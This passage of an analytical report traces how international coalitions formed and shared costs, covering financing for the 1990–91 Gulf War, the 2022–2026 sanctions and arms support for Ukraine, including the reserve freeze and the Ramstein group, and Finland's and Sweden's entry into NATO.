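The war cost the United States about $61 billion more than it would have spent on its forces in peacetime. By September 1992 other governments had given it almost $54 billion, or 88 percent of this extra cost. Weitsman reproduces the US Government Accountability Office's figures. Saudi Arabia gave $16.9 billion, Kuwait $16.1 billion, Japan $10 billion, Germany $6.5 billion and the United Arab Emirates $4.1 billion. South Korea gave $251 million, and eight others gave $30 million between them. Saudi Arabia and Kuwait supplied over 60 percent of the money, and most of the total came in cash.

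The $54 billion includes only what the United States received. Paul reports estimates of well over $150 billion for the whole coalition's direct expenses, including aid to other governments. Germany, for example, pledged about $9 billion in total, which included help for states other than the United States.

Most of this money arrived too late to explain why the coalition formed. The Navy's list, compiled from reports up to early 1991, shows that Kuwait had paid $2.5 billion of a promised $21 billion, and Saudi Arabia $1.6 billion of $14.6 billion. Hundreds of thousands of soldiers were already in place by then. The United States could act on promises and collect afterwards because it could borrow easily, while a poorer organiser would have had to wait for the cash.

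The two largest donors outside the Gulf also needed persuading. The Los Angeles Times' *Our Ounce of Prevention Saves the Allies Billions* complained that in the first weeks of the crisis Japan offered $1 billion and doubled it only after criticism, while Germany refused to pay at all. A German official reasoned that one nation should pay for a deployment that was mainly American. By early 1991, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Keeping an Eye on the Allies*, heavy pressure had raised Germany's pledge from about $3.5 billion to $9 billion and Japan's to $13 billion, though Japan had spent less than $2 billion of it.

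### Why some states gave more than others

Bennett, Lepgold and Unger studied these differences by tracing how each government reached its decisions and checking which rival explanation had predicted the result.

The collective action explanation, from the economists Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser, predicts buck-passing, in which small states leave the work to a large one that gains enough from Iraq's defeat to do it anyway. The balance-of-threat explanation predicts that the states most threatened by Iraq will give most. The alliance dependence explanation predicts that states will give more if they rely more on the organiser for their own defence, because they fear that it will abandon them later if they refuse now. Domestic politics and institutions may also block a government that wants to help, or change what it can offer.

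Their 1997 edited book, *Friends in Need*, extended the comparison and added the lessons leaders had drawn from history. According to the summary in Ashraf's *The Politics of Coalition Burden-Sharing* (2011), the book treats the United States, Britain, Egypt and France as the main military contributors, Japan and Germany as the main financial contributors, and Turkey, Syria, the Soviet Union and smaller powers such as Australia and Canada as political contributors. It treats Iran as the only state that contributed nothing. Under the theory, a state may free-ride, keep its distance, contribute willingly, or contribute because its ally has trapped it into doing so.

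Japan gave the clearest result. Iraq posed no military threat to it, and it would have benefited from an American victory without spending anything, so both balance of threat and collective action theories predicted a small contribution. Japan paid $10 billion, and the researchers infer that it did so because it depended on the United States for its security. They caution that Japan relied so heavily on American protection that the alliance dependence theory was almost certain to fit, so the case supports the theory less than a harder test would. They found no country that could settle the matter outright.

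Like Japan, Germany first refused and then made a large payment under American pressure. Katsuaki Terasawa and William Gates, cited by Weitsman, argue that intense lobbying led both countries to give more than they could expect to gain. Domestic limits help explain why they paid instead of fighting. Most Japanese lawyers and politicians read Article 9 of their constitution as a ban on using the country's forces abroad, and Germany had similar constitutional doubts about sending troops outside NATO's territory.

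No single explanation covers all the states that fought. The United States, the largest state, sent the largest force, which fits the collective action argument. Britain had joined the multinational force by 9 August, and historians cited in the 1994 article attribute its firmness partly to the habits of a former colonial power. A French official quoted there suggested that some in Paris feared an American success would leave France no room to operate in the region. That motive is closer to Schweller's idea of joining for gain than to fear of Iraq. Egypt had quarrelled with Iraq, needed money and wanted to recover its influence among Arab states, so almost every theory predicts that it would join.

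The Gulf monarchies' support is also hard to interpret. Iraq threatened them directly and they relied on the United States for protection, so balance of threat and alliance dependence predict the same behaviour. For this reason, Lee left the Arab members out of a study of American leadership during the crisis. Their support is weak evidence of whether other states would follow the United States.

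Ashraf criticises the research for ignoring military capability. A government may feel threatened, be dependent and be popular at home, yet still lack forces that it can move or that can work with an ally's. The omission matters more for speed than for the size of contributions, since a state can give money within weeks but needs years to build a division.

### Keeping the coalition together

Weitsman argues that a coalition put together quickly can fight well, and compares the Gulf coalition with NATO in its 1999 air campaign over Kosovo. NATO had fifty years of joint planning, but its members had to approve each target by consensus. They began with 51 approved targets and had 976 by June. In the first forty days, aircraft repeatedly bombed some minor targets for lack of new ones. The Gulf coalition had no standing procedures and could design its command to suit the task.

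Within two weeks of the invasion, the United States and Saudi Arabia had set up a joint planning staff. They then ran two parallel chains of command, with Arab and Islamic forces under Saudi control and most Western forces under American control. French ground troops worked under the Saudis at first. A coordination centre linked the two chains and settled disputes. American commanders banned alcohol and briefed their troops on Saudi customs. Weitsman considers these precautions essential to holding the coalition together.

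The arrangement had drawbacks. Americans did most of the planning for the offensive, with one British officer in the core team. Poor coordination contributed to deaths from friendly fire, which caused nearly a quarter of American casualties. Syria insisted as late as January that its troops had only a defensive role.

Weitsman presents the two wars as illustrations and does not claim that they prove her argument. They are also hard to compare because the threats differed. Iraq had seized a whole country and threatened others, whereas Serbian repression in Kosovo endangered few NATO members. The clearer threat could have produced greater unity however the members were organised, and Weitsman herself lists Iraq's weakness among the reasons for success. Her evidence is still enough to reject the idea that all members of a coalition must share a treaty before they can fight together.

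### What was ready on 2 August

The United States had prepared for a conflict in the region even without a treaty. In 1983 it had set up Central Command, a permanent headquarters for the Middle East, which grew out of a rapid deployment force created after Iranian revolutionaries took American diplomats hostage. By 1990 its commander, General Norman Schwarzkopf, had turned his attention from the Soviet Union to regional threats. In late July his staff rehearsed the defence of Saudi Arabia against an Iraqi attack in an exercise called Internal Look, so they had a draft plan to work from when Iraq invaded Kuwait a few days later.

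Coalition forces could also use the large airfields, military bases and modern ports that Saudi Arabia had built with its oil income during the 1970s and 1980s. Many had been built with the help of US Army engineers and were far bigger than Saudi Arabia's own forces required. The United States kept ships loaded with equipment at the island of Diego Garcia in the Indian Ocean. Its navy knew the Gulf well from protecting Kuwaiti tankers against Iranian attack in the late 1980s.

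Paul points out that many of the coalition's forces and weapons came from Western Europe and would have been unavailable if the Cold War had not ended, because they would have been needed to face the Soviet army. NATO had trained the forces for a different war, but British and American units could use much of that training in the desert. The coalition also drew on Washington's influence over Tokyo and Bonn, which it had acquired by guaranteeing their security for decades.

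### Could the invasion alone have produced this speed?

Iraq's invasion of Iran in September 1980 was as sudden, visible, violent and easy to attribute as its invasion of Kuwait ten years later, but no coalition formed. Freedman contrasts the Security Council's inaction in 1980 with its response in 1990. Iran's revolutionary government had alienated both superpowers and frightened its Arab neighbours, who urged others to support Iraq. In 1990 those neighbours felt that Saddam had misled them, and Kuwait had decent relations with both Washington and Moscow.

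The comparison is imperfect because the Cold War had ended in the meantime and Iraq had become more notorious. But it does show that a flagrant invasion isn't enough by itself to bring other states together quickly. It also matters who the victim is and whether the states nearest to the danger ask for help.

Iraq's invasion of Kuwait explains why governments acted in August 1990 and not in June. It turned a quarrel over debts and oil into an occupation, and it made restoring the old border a goal that governments could easily agree on. It also frightened the Saudis into admitting an American army they had long preferred to keep at a distance. The invasion explains less about the offensive, which required a further decision by Bush in November. In Freedman's account, what the occupiers were doing to Kuwait prompted that decision.

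The invasion also does not explain how quickly the troops arrived. If Saddam had attacked in 1985, the region's governments would probably have been just as alarmed, and Central Command would already have existed. But many of the American divisions in Germany could not have left, and a Soviet leader would have had little reason not to use his veto in the UN Security Council.

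## How did the sanctions and arms coalition for Ukraine form in 2022, and has it held?

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. Within four days, a group of governments had cut Russia's central bank off from about half of its foreign reserves. They restricted trade and finance and supplied weapons, but sent no troops to fight. They acted without the authority of the UN Security Council, because on 25 February Russia vetoed a resolution against the invasion. The United States had used the Council to keep its coalition together in 1990, but the members of the 2022 coalition had to rely on other ties and on several months of preparation.

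### The winter before the invasion

Russia massed troops near Ukraine in the autumn of 2021. On 3 December the *Washington Post* reported an American intelligence assessment that Russia was planning an offensive with as many as 175,000 troops. In January and February the American and British governments published more of their intelligence, including allegations that Russia was preparing a staged attack as a pretext for war and had considered whom to install as leader in Kyiv.

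Governments normally share such material privately. Publishing it made a pretext harder to use and gave every government the same warning at once, though a government could still disbelieve it. France's chief of defence staff said after the invasion that French intelligence had expected Russia to choose another option because it would lose so much by conquering Ukraine. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv on the day the invasion began.

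For much of Europe, the count should start on 24 February, the day of the invasion, but Washington had changed its assessment months earlier. The freeze on Russia's reserves came four days after the invasion and 87 days after the newspaper report of 3 December.

The American government spent part of that winter preparing sanctions with its allies. *When the body bags are coming out of Ukraine* (Boak, 2022) describes the work, drawing on interviews with American and European officials. In February negotiators met in Brussels, Paris, London and Berlin, often for six hours at a time. The Americans wanted to ban exports to Russia of semiconductors, computers, telecommunications equipment, lasers and sensors. Some Europeans hesitated because their companies would lose several billion dollars a year in sales. When the talks stalled, the American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, told her counterparts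 by phone that they would not want to be holdouts once the body bags were coming out of Ukraine. They all agreed before the invasion.

The EU had also prepared. One of its diplomats outlined possible penalties, including an export ban, as early as January, and its member states had kept sanctions on Russia in place since it first attacked Ukraine in 2014.

Raimondo credited the quick agreement to the threat of an imminent attack. Governments can evidently agree on expensive measures before a shock if they expect one soon. But no company would lose exports unless Russia invaded, so in early February the governments had only promised to bear a cost. The threat of sanctions did not deter Russia.

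### From 21 to 28 February

On 21 February Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, recognised two separatist regions of eastern Ukraine as independent states. The timeline in *The sanctions against Russia went from toothless to devastating overnight* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2022) shows a quick but mostly mild response. The United States restricted trade with the two regions and then sanctioned two Russian banks. Britain sanctioned five banks and three billionaires, and the EU sanctioned 351 members of the Russian parliament. Germany went furthest by halting the certification of Nord Stream 2, a new gas pipeline under the Baltic Sea.

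After Russia invaded three days later, the United States imposed the ban on technology exports and sanctioned more banks. Its measures then covered banks holding 80 percent of Russia's banking assets.

EU officials finished what they called the "Big Package" at about 11.30 p.m. on 25 February, and the European Commission announced it just before midnight. It named Putin and his foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov. Jones's chronology for Reuters (2022) also attributes the freeze of Russia's reserves to this package, but other accounts date the freeze two days later.

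The European Commission's *Joint Statement on further restrictive economic measures* (2022) followed on 26 February. In it, the Commission and the leaders of France, Germany, Italy, Britain, Canada and the United States committed to removing selected Russian banks from SWIFT, the messaging system that about 11,000 financial institutions use to send payment instructions. They also committed to stopping Russia's central bank from using its reserves to weaken the effect of the sanctions. They planned to take these measures within "the coming days".

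The EU announced on 27 February that it had finished its rules restricting transactions with Russia's central bank, according to Wiśniewska's *The West strikes a blow at the Russian economy*. The American ban took effect on 28 February, four days after the invasion began, and the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Prohibits Transactions with Central Bank of Russia and Imposes Sanctions* (2022) confirms that the EU's restrictions had come the night before. Canada's ban took effect the same day as the American one, according to the Department of Finance Canada's *Canada and G7 partners prohibit Russian Central Bank transactions* (2022). On 2 March the EU banned seven Russian banks from SWIFT and gave the company ten days to disconnect them.

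### What it means to freeze a country's reserves

A country's foreign reserves are mostly claims on other countries, such as deposits in foreign banks and foreign government bonds. Russia had about $630 billion in reserves. When the rouble falls, Russia's central bank can support its price by buying roubles with euros or dollars. It can also lend foreign currency to Russian banks that owe money abroad. But each of these transactions needs a foreign institution to carry it out.

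The American order barred US persons from any transaction with Russia's central bank, its finance ministry or its National Wealth Fund. The EU and the other governments issued similar bans. Russia still owns the assets, but it cannot sell them, move them or borrow against them.

The United States could not have done this alone. RANE (2022), a risk consultancy, reported that Russia was believed to hold only 16 percent of its foreign exchange reserves in dollar instruments. If so, an American freeze alone would have reached about $100 billion, and Russia could still have defended the rouble with its euros, pounds and yen. As in the joining game, each government gained much more from a freeze if the others joined, and in their joint statement the governments publicly assured one another that they would.

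Estimates of how much the freeze covered vary. Boak reports half of more than $600 billion, and Jones about $300 billion. *An unprecedented response to Russia's war in Ukraine* (Shagina, 2022) gives $400 billion. This figure may count everything except Russia's gold (about $140 billion) and Chinese yuan (about $80 billion) as frozen, since subtracting those from the total leaves close to $400 billion. The coalition could not freeze the gold or yuan, but Russia could not have sold large amounts of either quickly.

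The measures immediately weakened the rouble, which lost about a third of its value in trading outside Russia on 28 February. Russia's central bank raised its main interest rate from 9.5 to 20 percent, made exporters exchange 80 percent of their foreign earnings for roubles and barred foreigners from selling Russian securities. These controls and continuing income from oil and gas helped the rouble return to its pre-war level by April. The American order came with a licence for energy payments, and the coalition at first spared Gazprombank, which handled payments for Russian gas. Economists cited by Boak estimated that EU countries paid Russia more than €13.3 billion for fuel in the first three weeks of the war.

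### A measure the allies had not seen

The Americans prepared the export bans with their allies over weeks of meetings, but did not propose freezing Russia's reserves until the invasion had begun. Two senior officials told Boak, on condition of anonymity, that they had waited because Russia might have moved its money. They said the images of bombing and death led the Europeans to agree almost immediately. The allies put the freeze, a more drastic measure than the export bans, into force within four days of the invasion.

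This is the best evidence in the Ukraine case that a shock can make governments act quickly, but it comes from officials who had an interest in how the story was told and who spoke four weeks into the war, when the sanctions looked like a success. European officials may also have considered the measure themselves, since several governments had used it against smaller states such as Iran and Venezuela.

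The freeze was also easier to draft than the export controls, because it forbids dealings with a few named institutions, whereas an export ban has to specify thousands of products. The officials had spent the winter working together on the other sanctions, and the United States relied on an executive order against Russia that Biden had signed in April 2021. The allies therefore did not need to have discussed the freeze beforehand, but they may well have needed these existing working relationships and legal powers.

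### Who joined the sanctions and who stayed out

Shagina points out that Switzerland, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan joined Western measures against Russia for the first time. Switzerland mattered as a banking centre, and South Korea and Taiwan as makers of advanced electronics that Russia could not easily get elsewhere. Australia and Japan also took part.

None of these four had reason to expect a Russian attack, so fear of one explains little about why they joined. Singapore's foreign minister told its parliament that a world in which might is right would endanger small states. Taiwan, which China claims as its own territory, had an even more obvious interest in discouraging conquest. These governments seem to have been defending the rule against changing borders by force, which fits the idea that violating a border can bring distant states together.

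Many large states imposed no sanctions, including China, India, Brazil, South Africa, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, a NATO member. On 2 March, 141 states voted for a UN General Assembly resolution deploring the invasion, with five against and 35 abstaining, but only about 40 governments imposed sanctions. Brazil, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia and Turkey voted for the resolution, which required very little of them, and kept trading with Russia.

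The large states that abstained did not delay the freeze, because Russia did not hold most of its reserves in their currencies, but their abstention limited what sanctions could achieve later. China had already overtaken Germany as the main source of Russia's imports in 2021, and India and China went on to buy much of the oil that Europe gave up. Even though China stayed out of the coalition, RANE reported that its two largest state-owned banks stopped issuing letters of credit to Russian exporters, probably because they feared losing access to American financial markets.

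### Weapons and the Ramstein group

Some governments had armed Ukraine before the invasion. The United States and Britain had trained Ukrainian soldiers since 2015 and sent anti-tank missiles during the winter of 2021–22. Germany had a long-standing policy of not sending weapons to countries at war. In January 2022 it offered Ukraine 5,000 helmets and withheld permission for Estonia to pass on old East German howitzers.

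On 26 February, two days after the invasion, Germany reversed its policy on arming Ukraine and promised it 1,000 anti-tank weapons and 500 Stinger anti-aircraft missiles. The next day Chancellor Olaf Scholz announced a €100 billion fund for Germany's own armed forces.

On 28 February the EU agreed for the first time to finance lethal weapons for a country under attack, and set aside €450 million for them. Its treaties forbid military spending from the ordinary budget, so the money came from the European Peace Facility, a separate fund set up in 2021. Austria, Ireland and Malta abstained on the lethal aid but did not block it. The fund largely repaid members for weapons they sent from their own stocks, much like the Gulf War deployment subsidies that Henke describes. By May 2023 the members had increased the fund to €5.6 billion.

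For the first two months, governments made most of their arms donations separately. On 26 April, 61 days after the invasion began, the American defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, brought together officials from about 40 countries at Ramstein, an American air base in Germany. The gathering became the Ukraine Defense Contact Group, often called the Ramstein group, and met roughly once a month at first. Ukraine presents its needs, and members announce their contributions in front of one another.

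Members later formed smaller groups to supply particular kinds of equipment. By the end of 2024 there were eight of these "capability coalitions", according to *Ukraine Support After Three Years of War* by Bomprezzi, Cherepinskiy and colleagues. Latvia and Britain led the drone coalition, which had raised €0.5 billion.

The decision to send Western tanks took far longer than the first promises of missiles. In the spring of 2022, Poland and the Czech Republic sent Soviet-designed T-72 tanks, which Ukrainian crews already knew how to drive and repair. Ukraine also wanted the German-made Leopard 2, because many European armies owned it and could share the work of supplying it. Those countries needed Germany's permission to pass the tanks on, and Scholz did not want Germany to move without the United States. Britain promised 14 of its own tanks on 14 January 2023. A meeting at Ramstein on 20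 January ended without a German decision, but five days later Germany and the United States both announced that they would send tanks, which gave Germany the American contribution it had held out for.

### Why the freeze took days and the tanks took months

The table shows how many days after the invasion each commitment was made and took effect. For weapons, the second figure is the number of days until the first delivery.

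| Measure | Commitment | In force or first delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze of central bank reserves | 2 | 4 |
| Removal of seven banks from SWIFT | 2 | 16 |
| German self-propelled howitzers | 71 | 117 |
| EU ban on seaborne Russian crude oil | 99 | 284 |
| German Leopard 2 tanks | 335 | 396 |
| American Abrams tanks | 335 | 578 |

Part of the difference is practical. The reserves were held in institutions under the members' own laws, so a government could freeze them by publishing an order. A howitzer needs transport to the front, a trained crew, ammunition of the right calibre, spare parts and somewhere to be repaired. The freeze also had to come quickly because delay would have given Russia time to move its money. Delay made tanks less useful too, but it did not let Russia put them out of reach.

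The difference between legal orders and heavy equipment explains only part of the table. Governments also moved faster on sanctions that did relatively little harm at home than on those that threatened their energy supplies. The EU's oil ban was a legal order, but it took 99 days to adopt and another 185 to take effect. European countries depended heavily on Russian fuel, and Hungary held out until it won an exemption for oil arriving by pipeline. The United States, which imported much less Russian oil, banned it on 8 March.

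The Leopards were delayed mainly by Germany's decision to send them, which took 335 days. The tanks arrived 61 days later. Germany worried about how Russia might respond and did not want to face that risk alone. In the joining game, the American promise to send Abrams tanks lowered c, the cost of joining. Germany's decision in January 2023 came out of bargaining among allies, not a new attack comparable with the invasion. The first Abrams arrived 243 days after the decision to send them, so practical problems mattered much more in their case.

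The first deliveries also depended on stockpiles that governments could not quickly replace. Bomprezzi and colleagues find that more than 70 percent of military aid came from existing stocks in 2022. By 2024, about two-thirds came from new orders to the arms industry. Christoph Trebesch, who leads the research project behind these figures, said in an October 2025 Kiel Institute release that buying new weapons often takes months or years. The same countries, with the same resolve, would therefore be slower to arm another country today if they had not rebuilt their stocks.

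### How much of the promised aid arrived

Germany's Kiel Institute for the World Economy has tracked government aid to Ukraine since early 2022. Its *Ukraine Support Tracker* originally focused on commitments, meaning all the aid a government had promised. In February 2024, with *Europe has a long way to go to replace US aid*, the institute also began reporting allocations, which are aid that a government has delivered or assigned to a specific package for delivery. Allocations are a better guide to what Ukraine receives, but some allocated aid may not have arrived yet.

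| Donor and type of aid | Date | Promised (€ billion) | Paid out or allocated (€ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main donors, budget support | June 2022 | Over 30 | About 6 paid out |
| EU and its members, all aid | January 2024 | 144 | 77 allocated |
| Germany, military aid | January 2024 | 17.7 | 9.4 allocated |
| Britain, military aid | January 2024 | 9.1 | 4.8 allocated |
| Denmark, military aid | January 2024 | 8.4 | 4.5 allocated |

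Germany, Britain and Denmark had each allocated just over half of what they had promised. Some of the gap was planned, because governments had promised part of the money for later years. Norway, for example, had a multi-year programme. But money set aside for later years could not supply the weapons Ukraine needed immediately.

Deliveries of heavy weapons differed more between donors. By 7 June 2022 Germany had sent no heavy weapons and only a third of the military support it had promised. The United States had delivered about ten times as much as Germany by value. After a year of war Ukraine had received between 65 and 75 percent of the heavy weapons it was promised, according to a Kiel researcher quoted in European Pravda's *Ukraine Still Waiting for a Quarter of Heavy Weapons Promised by West* (2023).

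By the end of May 2023, the delivered share had fallen to slightly more than half, the Kiel Institute reported that summer. The share can fall even while deliveries continue, because new promises lower it until the equipment arrives, and donors had promised many more weapons in early 2023, including the Western tanks. The Czech Republic, Poland, Slovakia and Slovenia had delivered more than 80 percent of their promised heavy weapons. These countries were closer to the war and owned Soviet-designed equipment that Ukraine could use straight away.

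A more recent Kiel study shows how much the total can depend on what a government counts as aid. Germany reports €100 billion in bilateral aid to Ukraine, but the Kiel Institute concluded in October 2026 that only €41.7 billion of this was actual bilateral aid. Another €35.9 billion was spent inside Germany, largely on Ukrainian refugees, and €22 billion was military aid promised for the future. Even the €41.7 billion may overstate what has arrived, because it includes €11.6 billion from the 2026 military budget, and it is unclear how much of that Germany has spent, according to NV's *Only €41.7B of Germany's €100B Ukraine aid reached the country, Kiel finds* (2026).

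### Europe and the United States up to 2024

From 2022 to 2024, the United States allocated €64 billion in military aid to Ukraine and European donors allocated €62 billion. Europe gave more financial and humanitarian aid, €70 billion compared with €50 billion from the United States. Aid from all donors totaled €267 billion, or about €80 billion a year by Bomprezzi and colleagues' estimate.

American support was already unreliable in this period. Congress blocked new aid from mid-2023 to early 2024, and the administration had used up its military funds by the end of 2023. European aid continued, and by early 2024 Europe's total military aid had caught up with America's. Domestic politics caused the American pause, not any change on the battlefield or in Russia's aims. Schweller gives domestic politics as one of the reasons for weak responses to danger.

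The sums look smaller as a share of the donors' economies. Estonia and Denmark allocated more than 2.5 percent of their 2021 GDP over the three years, counting their share of EU aid. Germany, Britain and the United States each gave less than 0.2 percent a year. Bomprezzi and colleagues point out that Germany's tax break for diesel fuel costs three times as much per year as its military aid to Ukraine.

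Germany gave 0.6 percent of its GDP for the Gulf War but only 0.4 percent for Ukraine over three years, although the fighting in Ukraine was much closer to Germany. Heavy American pressure on Germany in 1990–91 probably explains part of the difference. The alliance dependence explanation would also have predicted a large German payment in 2022, but Germany could point to the cost of hosting refugees and giving up Russian gas.

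### The American withdrawal in 2025

The United States announced its last package of donated military aid on 9 January 2025, eleven days before Donald Trump returned to the presidency. It was worth $500 million, according to the Kiel Institute (2025). In March the new administration briefly suspended arms deliveries and intelligence sharing. But it stayed in part of the coalition, and in October it sanctioned Russia's two largest oil companies.

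American military aid averaged €17.3 billion a year from 2022 to 2024. In 2025 it consisted of the January package, worth about €0.4 billion after adjusting for inflation. In *Europe steps up* (2026), Trebesch and Nishikawa put the fall in all American aid at 99 percent and judge that Europe almost made up for it. European military aid was 67 percent above its average for the previous three years, and financial and humanitarian aid was 59 percent above. Military aid from all donors was still 13 percent lower, according to the Kiel Institute's *Ukraine support after 4 years of war* (2026). In July and August it was 43 percent below its monthly average for the first half of the year.

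Fewer countries carried the burden of military aid. Germany allocated €9 billion in 2025, Britain €5.4 billion, Sweden €3.7 billion, Norway €3.6 billion and Denmark €2.6 billion, according to Euromaidan Press' *Germany triples, Britain doubles* (2026). Italy, with a much larger economy than any of the three Nordic countries, allocated €0.3 billion. Northern Europe has 8 percent of the donors' combined GDP but supplied a third of European military aid, while Southern Europe has 19 percent and supplied 3 percent. Eastern Europe's share of the aid fell from 17 percent in 2022 to 2 percent.

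These figures do not all have the same cause, though they look like buck-passing. Finland and the Baltic states gave heavily from their stockpiles in 2022, so they have fewer spare weapons left to send, and they are now spending more on their own defence. That excuse is harder to make for Italy, which gave little from the beginning.

EU institutions supplied about half of Europe's financial and humanitarian aid in 2022 and almost 90 percent in 2025. Their loans and grants spread the cost among members roughly in proportion to GDP, whereas military aid still depends on what each government volunteers. Pooling the money largely prevents members from leaving the cost to others, but it can require unanimous agreement, which lets any member delay the aid.

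EU leaders agreed on a €90 billion loan to Ukraine in December 2025, but it was blocked for months and received formal approval only in April 2026, according to a Kiel Institute release of June 2026. In the first four months of 2026, Europe's financial and humanitarian aid fell to about €500 million a month, less than a fifth of the 2025 average. Military aid, which most governments could give without the others' agreement, fell much less, from €2.4 billion a month in 2025 to €2 billion.

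Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán, had repeatedly obstructed EU support for Ukraine. He lost an election in April 2026, and DW (2026) expected less resistance from European leaders as a result. Once the loan was approved, EU institutions moved quickly, allocating nearly €11 billion in May and June, mostly through the loan.

### Buying American weapons

Europe has replaced most of the American money but not the American weapons. In July 2025 NATO launched the Prioritized Ukraine Requirements List (PURL). Through it, allies other than the United States pay for weapons for Ukraine, mainly from American military stockpiles. 24 donors had contributed more than €3.7 billion by December 2025. PURL was by then supplying about three-quarters of the Patriot missiles reaching Ukraine and nearly 90 percent of its other air defence missiles. Patriot is an American system and one of the few that can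 shoot down ballistic missiles.

The United States has therefore gone from organiser and largest donor to a supplier that other members pay. Allies also paid the United States in 1990–91, but it led that coalition.

European donors became more dependent on American weapons in the first half of 2026. They ordered at least €3 billion of military aid from American companies, around 30 percent of everything they bought from the arms industry for Ukraine, according to the Kiel Institute's *Ukraine Support Tracker* (2026) for August. Some also order from Ukrainian manufacturers, whose share of new procurement rose from 4 percent in late 2024 to 22 percent in the second half of 2025. Buying from Ukrainian manufacturers works well for drones but does not yet provide a substitute for the Patriot air defense system.

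### The coalition in late 2026

The contact group held its 37th meeting on 17 November 2026 at NATO headquarters in Brussels. The German and British defence ministers hosted it (NATO, 2026), whereas an American defence secretary had called the first. The group has 57 countries, and 15 announced new contributions, according to two reports by the Ukrainian news site h.ua, *На «Рамштайні» оголосили додаткову допомогу Україні на посилення ППО* and *На 37-му «Рамштайні» оголосили нові пакети військової допомоги Україні* (both 2026). Germany confirmed a €1 billion package, mostly for air defence, and Norway confirmed one of about $800 million. Finland and Sweden, which have joined NATO since the invasion, also made pledges.

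Membership has grown from about 40 countries to 57, but a much smaller number give most of the aid. NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, complained about this imbalance at the meeting, according to B.T.'s *Ukraines allierede lover at sende luftforsvar og droner til Ukraine* (2026), and the Nordic defence ministers pressed other governments to contribute more.

The reserve freeze has lasted too. It originally had to be renewed every six months by a unanimous EU vote, which gave any member a veto. In December 2025 the EU used a different legal procedure to keep the assets immobilised indefinitely. Members have not agreed to spend the assets themselves, but the cash held in European depositories earns interest, which Ukraine's supporters use to repay loans and buy arms. By December 2026 this interest had paid for €317.5 million of German military aid, according to GAU's *Windfall profits financed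 German military assistance for Ukraine worth €317.5 million* (2026).

The coalition no longer has a single organiser, and its most powerful member is negotiating with Russia separately. On 19 November 2026 European and other leaders met in Berlin as the Coalition of the Willing, a group Britain and France started in 2025. They promised further aid the same day Trump met Putin in Shenzhen, according to The Irish Times' *European allies say more support crucial for Ukraine to withstand 'long' winter* (2026). Two days earlier, Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had asked the contact group for immediate deliveries of Patriot missiles. Europeans can pay for those missiles and send some from their own stocks, but they still need the United States to supply replacements.

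## How did Finland and Sweden go from non-alignment to NATO membership?

Like other European countries, Finland and Sweden responded to Russia's invasion of Ukraine by imposing sanctions and sending weapons, but they also gave up their long-standing policy of staying outside military alliances. They applied to join NATO 83 days after the invasion began. Finland became a member on day 404 and Sweden on day 742. NATO can admit a new member only if every existing member consents, whereas the governments that froze Russia's reserves could act without the countries that disagreed.

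The table draws mainly on NATO's *Enlargement and Article 10* (2024) and, for the Turkish and Hungarian votes, on the NATO Parliamentary Assembly's ratification tracker.

| Event | Date | Days since the invasion |
|---|---|---|
| Finland's president and prime minister back membership | 12 May 2022 | 77 |
| Turkey's president objects | 13 May | 78 |
| Finland and Sweden submit their applications | 18 May | 83 |
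| Turkey, Finland and Sweden sign a memorandum in Madrid | 28 June | 124 |
| NATO invites both countries | 29 June | 125 |
| Members sign the accession protocols | 5 July | 131 |
| 28 of the 30 members have ratified | Late September | About 215 |
| Hungary approves Finland | 27 March 2023 | 396 |
| Turkey approves Finland | 30 March | 399 |
| Finland joins | 4 April | 404 |
| Turkey approves Sweden | 23 January 2024 | 698 |
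| Hungary approves Sweden | 26 February | 732 |
| Sweden joins | 7 March | 742 |

Finland's and Sweden's applications count as their commitment, because applying exposed them to Russian retaliation before NATO had any duty to defend them. That duty began only when each country joined.

The count could also start on 17 December 2021, when Russia demanded that NATO stop admitting new members. This would add 69 days to every figure in the table. In *Finland and Sweden’s Move to NATO*, Forsberg (2022) says the demand convinced Finland's president, Sauli Niinistö, that keeping the option of joining was no longer enough. But in January 2022 only 28 percent of Finns wanted to join, so for most voters the shock was the invasion itself.

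### How opinion changed

In the thirty years after the Cold War, no regular poll found more than 30 percent of Finns in favour of NATO membership. The next table shows how quickly that changed. The figures are Forsberg's, except the Swedish one for May, which comes from *Sweden and Finland on the threshold of NATO membership*, a commentary by the Polish research institute OSW. Because the figures come from separate polls, small differences between them mean little.

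| 2022 | Finns in favour of joining (%) | Swedes in favour of joining (%) |
|---|---|---|
| January | 28 | – |
| February | 53 | – |
| March | 62 | 47 |
| April | – | 53 |
| May | 76 | 58 |

The SOM Institute at the University of Gothenburg has the longest consistent record of Swedish opinion on NATO, having asked about it in a national survey every autumn since 1994. In autumn 2021, 29 percent thought joining was a good proposal and 29 percent thought it a bad one. A year later, 64 percent thought it good and 14 percent bad. According to Jansson and Lundin (2024), in *Opinion on NATO*, the institute has never measured a larger one-year change in opinion. The survey cannot show whether voters changed their minds before their government did, because Sweden had already applied by autumn 2022.

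A rise between two polls might also reflect a difference in who answered. Weckman (2023), in *Public opinion and NATO*, allowed for this using surveys of about 1,000 people each, which a board under Finland's defence ministry commissions. Since 2005 the board has asked in the same words whether Finland should seek NATO membership, with "yes", "no" and "can't say" as the possible answers. Weckman compared 2007 with 2008, when Russia fought Georgia; 2013 with 2014, when it annexed Crimea; and 2021 with 2022.

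He uses multinomial logistic regression to estimate how much more likely people were to answer "yes" rather than "no" in the later year of each pair than in the earlier one. He separately estimates the same for "can't say" rather than "no". Both estimates adjust for gender, age, education, party and place of residence.

After the war in Georgia, the rise in "yes" answers narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.058), though more people became unsure. The rise after Crimea was significant, and the one in 2022 was much larger. In 2022 people also became more likely to answer "can't say" rather than "no", which Weckman reads as a possible step towards support. The board questioned different people each year, so the surveys cannot show how individuals changed their minds. Weckman points out that they also cannot separate a greater fear of Russia from the effect of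 hearing about NATO much more often.

The public debate in Finland also changed. In *How the Russian invasion of Ukraine depolarized the Finnish NATO discussion*, Xia, Gronow and colleagues (2022) report that overall support for joining NATO rose from 20–30 percent to 70–80 percent. They examined how people who had disagreed about NATO treated one another on Twitter, using 320,407 Finnish tweets posted between 30 December 2021 and 30 March 2022 that mentioned NATO or related words. They linked two users whenever one retweeted the other, since a retweet usually signals agreement, and used an algorithm to find groups whose members mainly retweeted each other.

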